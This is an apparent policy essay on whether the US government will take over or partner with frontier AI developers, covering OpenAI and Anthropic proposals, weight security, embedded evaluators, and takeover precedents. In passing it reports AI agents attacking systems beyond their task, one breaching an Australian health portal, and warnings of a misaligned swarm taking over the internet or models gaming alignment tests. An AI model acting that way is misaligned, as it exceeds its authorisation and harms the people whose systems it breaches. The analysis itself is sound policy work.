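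In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* argued that the United States should lead work on global technical standards. These would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly build their own successors, according to The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026). On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want AI labs to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

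It is unclear who would enforce the limits. In the newsletter commentary *AI*, Parekh (2026) found "no government role, no waiting period and no enforcement" in the November proposal. This may not be a change of policy, since the June blueprint presumably still stands. But an agreement among competitors to hold back a technology worth trillions of dollars seems to need an enforcer more than the testing scheme did.

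Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has been blunter about needing help. He wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed "for much longer". Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, paraphrases him as thinking that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, but that it can't manage the problem alone and that enforcing formal safety standards will take broader intervention, including international coordination. Under this plan, OpenAI would rely on someone else to stop other developers from scaling.

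Dean Ball, who criticized the Hawley-Blumenthal licensing bill, is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures. In a personal essay, he warned that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

### What Anthropic has asked for

*The Checklist* (2024), a personal essay by Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes what the company would have to get right at successive stages of AI progress. Bowman assumes that governments will step in by the last stage, when AI is broadly superhuman. He expects them and other important organizations to be so heavily involved by then that Anthropic will have little need to make major decisions on its own. He places most of the hard safety work in earlier stages and lists no tasks for the last one. If governments were not involved, Anthropic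 would have to make its largest decisions without a list of what to get right.

Amodei has worried more about who ends up with the power. In January 2026 he ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His reasons were that they control large data centers, know the most about using frontier models, and in some cases can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users every day.

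In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of frontier models that fail safety tests, including those from his own company, Anthropic. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's power to ground unsafe aircraft. He had previously favored transparency laws because he thought the risks were too vague in 2023 and 2024 to regulate well. He came to believe they were now clear enough partly because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities.

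Anthropic's formal proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would regulate models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. The rules would address biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state laws on frontier safety, while Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal.

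Amodei also wants limits on the government. He would restrict the blocking power to those four risks and protect it against political favoritism, and he wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. He worries that AI will soon be so capable that it "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". This counts against citing him in support of a government takeover, because a merged national project would concentrate control in the way he hopes to avoid.

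Amodei writes that the most powerful systems might one day resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes, and might then need more aggressive regulation. Aschenbrenner, who made a similar nuclear comparison, would probably take this as grounds for a government project. Amodei doesn't specify what the regulation would be, and thinks it would be a mistake to go further than the evidence supports.

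### Asking for a law that may come too late

Amodei's June essay begins by comparing the political system to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. The slowness Amodei describes is a problem for his own proposal.

He thinks that if current trends last "only a year or two longer", AI will probably become a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He also thinks AI could go "from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act. If "several" means three and both periods start in June 2026, AI would reach that level between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and the law would pass in mid-2029. The power to block dangerous models would then come one to two years after the models that most require it.

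Asking for government action that may come late isn't inconsistent, and Amodei gives reasons it could come in time. He thinks the visible risks and a public backlash have made politicians unusually willing to act, so Congress might move much faster than normal. He also wants laws that leave room for a quicker response to later dangers, and Anthropic supports state laws in the meantime. All of this raises the chance of timely action, but the June essay does not cover what Anthropic will do if the country of geniuses arrives first.

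A developer can be much less likely to succeed if the government acts late. In the earlier example of a developer guarding its weights, lowering the government's chance of acting in time from 60% to 20% cuts the developer's chance of success from 34% to 18%.

By September, Amodei was even more concerned about speed. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought that even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, and proposed three steps to gain that time:

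1. Developers give outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei acknowledges that parts of the second step are legally difficult and "will require government support". Competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, for example. The third step is entirely a job for governments. Anthropic can therefore finish only the first step by itself, and it wants governments to make its competitors take that step too.

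It wasn't clear that the administration would offer such support. Curi and colleagues reported that less than a week before the essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said "We can't pause", because China wouldn't. Amodei wants to slow down and opposes a full pause, so Bessent wasn't rejecting his proposal. But an administration that fears falling behind China above all might not be eager to help American companies slow down either.

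*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation. Parekh reports that the government could now block a training run inside a company, as well as a release, and calls this "something close to a license to train". This power is much stronger than the one Amodei requested in June. It would also address a weakness of any rule that applies only at release, because a model can escape or be stolen while the developer is still using it internally.

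Amodei also wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh notes that Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of only 14 days. The difference of 46 to 76 days roughly measures how far this part of the plan relies on the state. Amodei evidently thinks the longer wait would be right for the whole industry, but Anthropic has not imposed it on itself, presumably because it is worried about its competitors.

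Stopping altogether would be the strongest hedge. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Outsiders would find it hard to tell when that condition had been met, because it depends on what the company believes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a personal post in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Without such a plan, it is difficult to say exactly what Anthropic needs from the government.

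### The four questions

The table applies the earlier test for safety plans to the companies' published positions. It counts Amodei's essays as Anthropic's position and leaves out essays and remarks by other staff.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Does it state the expectation? | Partly. It names CAISI as the tester, and expects to work with governments on safety at times it leaves open | Partly. It describes the powers it wants a government to have, as a request and not as a forecast |
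| Has it prepared? | Shaping: proposals to build up CAISI. Hedging: release on time if CAISI is late, which protects only the schedule | Shaping: financial backing for its legislative proposals. Hedging: a 14-day wait before new models help with research |
| Which step fails without the state? | Joint work on serious safety problems before going further | Slowing competitors, coordinating with China, and part of the defense against the strongest hackers |
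| What evidence of state readiness does it offer? | Mostly evidence against: a long list of what CAISI still needs | Mostly evidence against: Amodei calls the policy apparatus "slow and rickety" |

The answers to the last question are the most useful for judging the assumption that governments will step in. Companies that want the government's help have an incentive to describe it as capable, yet these two describe an agency without permanent authority and a Congress that may take years to act. OpenAI points to strengths in intelligence and weapons expertise, but those belong to the national security agencies, and OpenAI thinks policymakers still have to direct these agencies to make their people and data available to CAISI.

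Amodei wants companies to "work with the government to defend against major threat actors", while Anthropic's formal proposal makes developers responsible for protecting weights. A superintelligence developer would probably need the state most for security, since RAND doubts that a company alone can keep out a determined foreign government. Neither June proposal provides for government guards or a protected federal site.

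In the companies' formal proposals, the government acts as an examiner, perhaps a strict one. The more dramatic possibilities, such as a government AGI project or the state taking over the largest decisions, come from Altman's answers on X and Bowman's essay. Critics who say that developers are planning to hand superintelligence to the government, and supporters who find this reassuring, both give these informal remarks too much weight.

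### Do warnings invite nationalization?

Palantir's chief executive, whose company sells software to the military, said in remarks reproduced by Slashdot that technology companies should expect the government to nationalize their technology if they take away white-collar jobs and also "screw the military". David Sacks, the investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI, has argued that developers invite nationalization by warning about how dangerous AI is.

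Sacks has a point about how officials are likely to reason. Amodei writes that powerful AI would probably be "the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation". Most governments that believed this would want more access to powerful AI than a customer gets. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on officials coming to believe it.

The events of 2026 fit the Palantir executive's version better. The Defense Department was arguing with Anthropic over the terms of military use when it threatened the company with the Defense Production Act, and Altman said he sensed the threat of nationalization "behind a lot of the questions" people asked him that weekend. But the warnings about losing control had led by September to Bessent's remark that the country couldn't pause. The two causes are hard to separate completely, since a company that thinks its product is dangerous is also more likely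 to restrict how the military uses it.

Amodei has responded to this kind of criticism, without naming Sacks, by saying that he has a duty to be open about the risks. He rejects the view that AI needs "better marketing", because he thinks people have good reasons to worry about AI, and he regards public concern as "democratic accountability working as it should". This seems right if the warnings are true, because developers who kept quiet to stay in private hands would deny the government information it needs to decide whether to step in. If the warnings are exaggerated, developers should correct them for that reason, whatever the effect on nationalization.

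### Who should set the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes Amodei's September plan from the opposite direction. He accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but objects to letting the AI industry shape its own regulation. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to go public, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

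Karpf is particularly skeptical of Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. The government requires banks to accept supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill, and who might hope to work there later, are in a much weaker position. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

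He also cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who has argued that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. This is relevant to Amodei's problem with Congress because an agency can use its existing legal powers without waiting for a new law. But liability comes after harm, and Amodei hopes to stop dangerous models beforehand.

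The developers' best reply is that they agree with much of this criticism. OpenAI admits that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and wants democratically accountable standards to replace them. Amodei had asked in June for the government to have the power to block models, including Anthropic's, and in November, after Karpf wrote, he extended the request to training runs. A company that wanted only comfortable self-regulation would be unlikely to ask for that. Until such a law exists, someone has to decide how fast to develop AI, and voluntary restraint is better than none.

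This reply works better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. OpenAI says that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", but its blueprint lets each lab decide whether to release the models it builds. According to Karpf, Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, responded favorably to Amodei's September plan. Their support commits them to little as long as nobody can enforce the plan.

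Alex Bores, a New York legislator, suspects that AI developers' public positions may not match their lobbying. Curi and colleagues quote his remark that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. According to Parekh, Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation for the Congress that takes office in January 2027. Lobbying on those bills will show whether the developers support a government power to block their models when Congress could actually grant it.

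## What AI developers have done to prepare

If the leaders of an AI company seriously expected a government to take over or join their work, they would have plenty to do beforehand. They would

- secure the weights against foreign intelligence services, so that there was still something to guard
- get key staff cleared for classified work
- agree with an agency on whom to call in an emergency
- give outsiders enough access that someone else could take over oversight
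- settle who in the company may hand over control.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have defense contracts, but a contract counts as preparation for a government takeover or partnership only if it makes it easier for the state to protect or direct the most capable unreleased models. Selling a government the use of a finished model doesn't count, because the company still guards and trains the next one. By December 2026, developers had publicly done the most about outside access and the least about handing over control.

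### How secure the weights are

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the strongest attack that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attack | Rough budget of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
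| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

A government that believed a rival was close to superintelligence would presumably make theft a top priority, so SL5 is the relevant level here.

Published security targets are lower. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, activated in May 2025, aims to stop most attackers but explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework goes up to SL4, for models that could fully automate AI research. Both are among the twelve frontier safety policies listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Practice may have been looser than policy in places. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group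 FAR.AI, developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' laptops.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to set concrete requirements for the top security level. Its 43 controls adapt a federal catalogue of security measures to AI data centers. It aims for protection against states by 2028 or 2029 and starts with buildings, hardware and staff, because developers have to plan these years ahead. Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" implies a date of mid-2027 or mid-2028. If both dates hold, states could have reason to make stealing the weights a top priority well before anyone can stop them.

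In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level sooner. This would prepare developers for a partnership with the state, because the government would help build the protection before any theft. Under the more modest June proposal that accompanied Amodei's essay, developers would share details of their security with a designated agency on request, so officials would at least know how secure a developer was if they were asked to take it over.

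### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and align the model more reliably, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment projects.

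This is the clearest case of a developer giving something up for better security. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the earlier formula, Anthropic is trying to raise *a*, its chance of success without the state.

Six weeks is enough time to tighten access rules and fix software, but far too little to build an SL5 data center. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project modeled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which may explain part of the difference.

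A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and be using its computing power for later stages of training. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, but the reassignment of staff makes it less likely, because a company only waiting for the next cycle would have little reason to move 100 people off the work.

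The delay isn't evidence that Anthropic expects a government to take over. In Amodei's explanation, no government agency helps decide when the security is good enough, and a company that expected to work without government involvement for years would have the same reasons to improve its security.

### Cleared staff

Spies can steal ideas as well as weights, so guarding the weights would not be enough. A later RAND report extends the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. It warns that these insights are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A government that took over would therefore want to vet the researchers, and a developer that expected this would start vetting them early, because clearances can take months.

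Little is publicly known about how many researchers at the frontier developers hold security clearances. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports from June 2026 that Anthropic had embedded half a dozen engineers with the NSA to work on offensive cyber operations. Their experience with an intelligence agency would presumably help in a partnership. But their job is to help the NSA use AI against foreign targets, while a state project of the kind Aschenbrenner describes would need a few hundred cleared researchers to build the AI.

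In the same month, according to CFR, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. A developer that had not already worked out which of its teams could function under such a rule would have to do so with little warning, during a crisis.

### Whom to call

Some developers have promised to tell governments about dangerous models. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy commits the company to notify an unnamed US government body when a model needs more than the company's basic protections. Under its own policy, Google DeepMind aims to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that the company has not dealt with. The legal framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June counts the theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident".

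In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was at least nine weeks, which is one and a half times Anthropic's minimum delay to pretraining.

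If OpenAI took weeks to notice what its agent had done, it needed better monitoring, and an agreed emergency contact would not have helped. If it noticed and waited, it needed a rule requiring it to call the government. Either failure would ruin a plan for the state to step in at the critical moment, because officials would not know that they needed to act.

OpenAI probably has much better contacts in Washington than in Australia, whose government it would not expect to have as a partner. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography that their models found, so some channel exists. However, it is harder for a company to report that its own system has broken into a government database, and a takeover might begin with that kind of report.

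Routine contact between developers and the government also seemed incomplete in 2026. *After Mythos*, from the think tank IAPS, recommended that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and the data centers that hold their weights, for voluntary threat detection. This suggests that the partnerships did not already cover them. Amodei has welcomed White House steps toward an incident hotline with China, but a hotline between governments is useful only after a developer has told its own government about an incident.

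### Outsiders inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work within a company and examine its models and safety practices. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

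METR used such access in its first large assessment, in November, to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, studying internal data and holding about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

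The public can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was withholding details that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including unwelcome ones. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

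The effort involved may be the most useful finding for a government thinking of stepping in. Two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, mainly on one question and with a cooperative company. Officials who arrived during an emergency would have many questions and much less time. They could learn faster from evaluators who already knew the company, but only if someone had arranged for the evaluators to brief them and for an agency to receive the redacted evidence.

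Even with better access to the companies' data, a state that took over oversight would still have to rely on uncertain judgments about risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. She also worries that training may have taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests without making them safer.

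OpenAI's program is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Six Apollo staff have four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

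Apollo used that right in early December, when its head of research said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that outside researchers were concerned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

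When OpenAI announced its AI safety program, AI safety researchers told NPR that it fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the program may well satisfy the White House accord, but not Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

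Even Anthropic's arrangement with METR only partly prepares for a government role. METR can publish a warning, but it can't order Anthropic to stop a training run, and neither developer has to keep its evaluators. Having evaluators in place would make it easier for a government to take charge of oversight, but it wouldn't give any official the authority to do so.

### Who may hand over control

If a chief executive decides that a new model is too dangerous for a private company to keep and wants to move its weights to a federal site, someone must have the authority to agree. Two founding documents are natural places to look for a rule, but neither provides for a transfer of control to a state.

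OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A government project might qualify, but the charter doesn't specify this, and it leaves the terms to case-by-case agreements. Because the commitment applies only when another project is ahead, it gives no guidance to a leading developer that wants to hand its own work to a government.

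Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust would eventually choose a majority of the board. The trustees could therefore appoint directors who favored a handover to the government, but in that description Anthropic gave no procedure for a handover and didn't say when one would be justified.

Either company could still have such a rule outside these two documents, in its bylaws, shareholder agreements or confidential board resolutions. A secret rule might let the company act quickly, but officials could not account for it in their plans.

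Without a rule, ordinary corporate law would apply, and it can be slow. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where a company needs a shareholder vote, with at least 20 days' notice, to sell or lease substantially all of its assets. It is uncertain whether lending a government one model's weights would count, and a board might reasonably decide that it didn't. But Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 2026, and some of them might sue over the loss of its most valuable property. The board could reduce that risk by deciding in advance who may approve an emergency transfer, which agency would receive the weights, and on what terms the company would get them back.

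## Precedents in history and law

The US government has taken control of private companies many times, and people who expect it to take over AI development often treat this history as evidence. Aschenbrenner, for example, relies on the atomic bomb project. The famous cases had little in common. The government built the bomb through a new organization, ran the railroads for two years before giving them back, and bought most of General Motors but left the company to make the cars. In each case it had a statute, the owners' consent, or both. A president who wanted to take a developer's model weights without its consent might have no statute that allowed it.

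### The Manhattan Project

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. The United States tested one almost six years later.

| Date | Event | Months since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 1939 | Einstein signs the letter | 0 |
| October 11, 1939 | An adviser delivers it to Roosevelt | 2 |
| December 6, 1941 | Officials commit to a full-scale effort | 28 |
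| September 17, 1942 | General Leslie Groves takes command | 37 |
| July 16, 1945 | First test, in New Mexico | 71 |

The US government took 28 months to commit to building an atomic bomb and 43 more to produce one. Neglect caused some of the first delay. The first federal grant for the work was $6,000. In 1941 Lyman Briggs, the official in charge, received British findings that a bomb was feasible and locked them in his safe without showing them to his committee. Mark Oliphant, a physicist working in Britain, had to fly to the United States to make the case in person. The findings reached Roosevelt that October, and the full-scale effort began within two months, on the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

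*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that even spending 40% of GDP from 1932 would probably not have produced an atomic bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew how to divide the problem into parts for separate teams. By 1942 scientists did know, and the US government could speed up the work by paying for several approaches at once.

AI seems to be past that early stage, at least by one of the signs that Levin and Maas proposed. In 2020 they argued that a crash program for AGI would be premature, partly because no AI lab had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding. They also thought that private funders could not afford a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which cost about 0.4% of GDP at its peak. That share is now roughly $120 billion a year, about the yearly average of the private Stargate plan over its four years. A government project today would therefore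 take over a crash program that companies had already started and funded.

Officials could skip much of the 28 months, since they would not need to find out whether the technology works. The nine months between the decision of December 1941 and Groves's appointment are a more relevant precedent, because it took that long to put the work under a single command even though the country was at war and hardly anyone resisted. Nine months is within the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's September warning about misaligned agents.

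### Contracts, seizure and shares

Even the Manhattan Project depended on private contractors. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Aircraft production worked similarly on a much larger scale. American companies built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and more than 95,000 in 1944. The government set the targets, rationed the aluminum and paid for many of the factories, while the companies managed the work.

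This was still slow compared with AI development. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941, finished its first complete bomber in autumn 1942, and reached the planned rate of about one an hour in 1944. Seizing a company didn't reliably help. The Navy seized Brewster, a struggling aircraft maker, in April 1942 and replaced its managers, but Brewster never became a dependable supplier, and the Navy canceled its contracts in 1944.

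The aircraft model is the closest precedent for the joint venture Aschenbrenner expects. But the US government and its allies were the only customers for bombers, which gave officials great influence over the companies that built them. Frontier AI developers earn most of their money from other customers.

The federal takeover of American railroads during the First World War shows how seizure can work when a law already allows it. A 1916 statute let the president take over transportation systems in wartime. Woodrow Wilson used it almost nine months after the United States entered the war, when loaded freight cars were clogging the lines to the eastern ports. Federal control began on December 28, 1917. Most railroad managers and workers kept their jobs, and in March 1918 Congress guaranteed the owners a payment based on their average income in earlier years. The government returned the railroads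 to their owners on March 1, 1920, after losing more than a billion dollars running them for 26 months.

Bogart (2009) studied railroad nationalizations across many countries between 1860 and 1912. They were more common where neighboring states had stronger militaries, which supports the idea that rivalry with China will push the US government toward control of AI. But they were also more common where the executive faced few constraints, which makes the United States a less likely candidate. Nationalization also slowed the growth of the rail networks, which is a bad sign for an AI project meant to stay ahead of rivals.

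The US government became an owner reluctantly during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. George W. Bush defended his administration's rescues by saying he was "a free market guy", according to Jacobin's *Nationalization Is as American as Apple Pie* (2019). In February 2009 Citigroup essentially proposed giving the government 30% to 40% of the bank. *Bank Nationalization* (Elliott, 2009) describes officials spending much of their time assuring markets that they wanted to avoid nationalization. That July the government took about 61% of the reorganized General Motors. It had already forced out the chief executive as a condition of aid, but it left decisions about cars to the company and sold its last shares in December 2013. The government kept its stake in Continental Illinois longer. It took 80% of the failing bank in 1984, and the bank stayed nationalized until 1991, according to In These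 Times' *Nationalization Is a Great American Tradition*.

These companies accepted public ownership because they were failing. A developer that can raise money privately has no such reason, though this could change if investors lost confidence while it still owed tens of billions of dollars for computing power.

### Counting the cases

People remember takeovers better than decisions to leave an industry alone. The US government eventually left strong encryption largely to industry, even though it mattered so much to the NSA. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while giving the government a way to listen. Few people bought it, software companies lobbied against controls, and in 2000 the government relaxed most of its limits on exporting encryption products. By then the mathematics was public and ordinary businesses depended on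 encryption.

Genetic engineering is another precedent. In 1974, scientists called for a pause on some experiments, and in 1977 Congress considered several bills but passed none. Institutions that took federal research money had to follow the federal safety guidelines, while private companies followed them voluntarily.

Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009* collects the cases in which the government did act. In Jacobin, he wrote that these involved hundreds of businesses between 1909 and 2009. His list, which the history site Bunk reprinted, includes the gunmaker Smith & Wesson in the First World War and the savings and loan industry in the 1980s. The government seized hundreds of the companies during the Second World War and its aftermath, many of them briefly to end strikes. Hanna told The New Republic that he had found no "larger trends or rhyme or reason"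 in why the government chose one kind of intervention over another. A history of takeovers also leaves out the companies that the government left alone, so it can't be used to estimate the probability of a takeover.

*Will the US government control the first AGI* attempts to estimate a base rate for government control from past innovations. It defines control as the ability to make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying an innovation. By that standard, the government controlled 35% of the innovations in the sample from wartime or the Cold War and 19% of those from peacetime. The rate was 38% for projects costing a billion dollars or more and 24% for cheaper ones. Adjusting for AGI's likely cost and for geopolitical tension gives an illustrative estimate of 30% to 31%, close to the 34% from the 2025 forecasting workshop. The sample is small, and a commenter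 called the data sketchy and thought the study had applied the idea of government control poorly.

### What the government would get

When Wilson took over the railroads, the government acquired nearly everything it needed to run them. A state could also seize a frontier AI developer's chips, data centers and other assets, but jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that this would not be enough to stay at the frontier. The writer, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, thinks that much of a developer's ability is tacit knowledge, which people carry in their heads and have never written down. Researchers choose the settings for an expensive training run partly on instinct, and sometimes can't explain why an experiment worked.

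The essay's main evidence is Meta, which hired top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but was still not back among the leading labs when jhallard wrote. If money and talent together can't reproduce a successful team, a government order seems unlikely to do better.

Researchers can also leave. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many of the most important researchers are already rich. The Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude, would prevent the government from ordering them to stay.

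The essay describes an imagined takeover. The government first gets a copy of an existing model, which falls behind the frontier within three months. It then demands the newest model, discovers that the model refuses some military tasks, and compels the company to retrain it. Three or four key people resign, and the rest stop working late. Investors lower the company's valuation, and it can no longer pay for the computing power it has ordered. A federal bailout brings board seats and security clearances, and the government ends up in control of a developer that is no longer at the frontier.

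An AI developer's staff might not object to what the government wants. Fear of a German bomb drew scientists, many of them refugees from Europe, into the Manhattan Project. A comparable fear about AI might keep researchers at work under federal control, especially if the developer's leaders had asked for that control.

The argument also applies much more to building better models than to guarding or stopping existing ones. Guards can protect a data center without knowing how to train a model. A government that wanted a developer to stop training would succeed even if every researcher quit, unless they all joined a competitor.

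Automation may weaken the argument further, as jhallard acknowledges. A developer that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can resist pressure far better than one in which 15 executives oversee automated research. In its November assessment, METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that this change has started. The weights of a model that can do AI research also contain some of the know-how. The state may therefore find a takeover easiest just before superintelligence, when it has the least time to organize one.

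AI developers also have customers and investors, which would complicate a government takeover in ways the Manhattan Project never faced. The Cairo Review points out that frontier developers are tied to cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products, and that a direct takeover would raise questions about liability and intellectual property that the government could not settle quickly. It expects Washington to prefer an arrangement like the defense industry's, in which companies stay privately owned and the government gets priority in a crisis.

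Some of the owners are foreign. SoftBank, a Japanese company, is one of OpenAI's largest investors, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic before it went public. The trade agreement between the United States and Singapore lets investors take claims of uncompensated expropriation to international arbitration. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so the British government would probably want a say in any American takeover of its work.

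### The Defense Production Act

People discussing a takeover most often cite the Defense Production Act, whose Title I contains the powers of compulsion. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two of them. The government can require companies to fill its orders first, which it does regularly. It can also make a company accept a contract, or "allocate" materials, services and facilities on conditions that the president chooses. Agencies used the allocation power to ration metals during the Korean War but have barely used it since, so its limits are uncertain.

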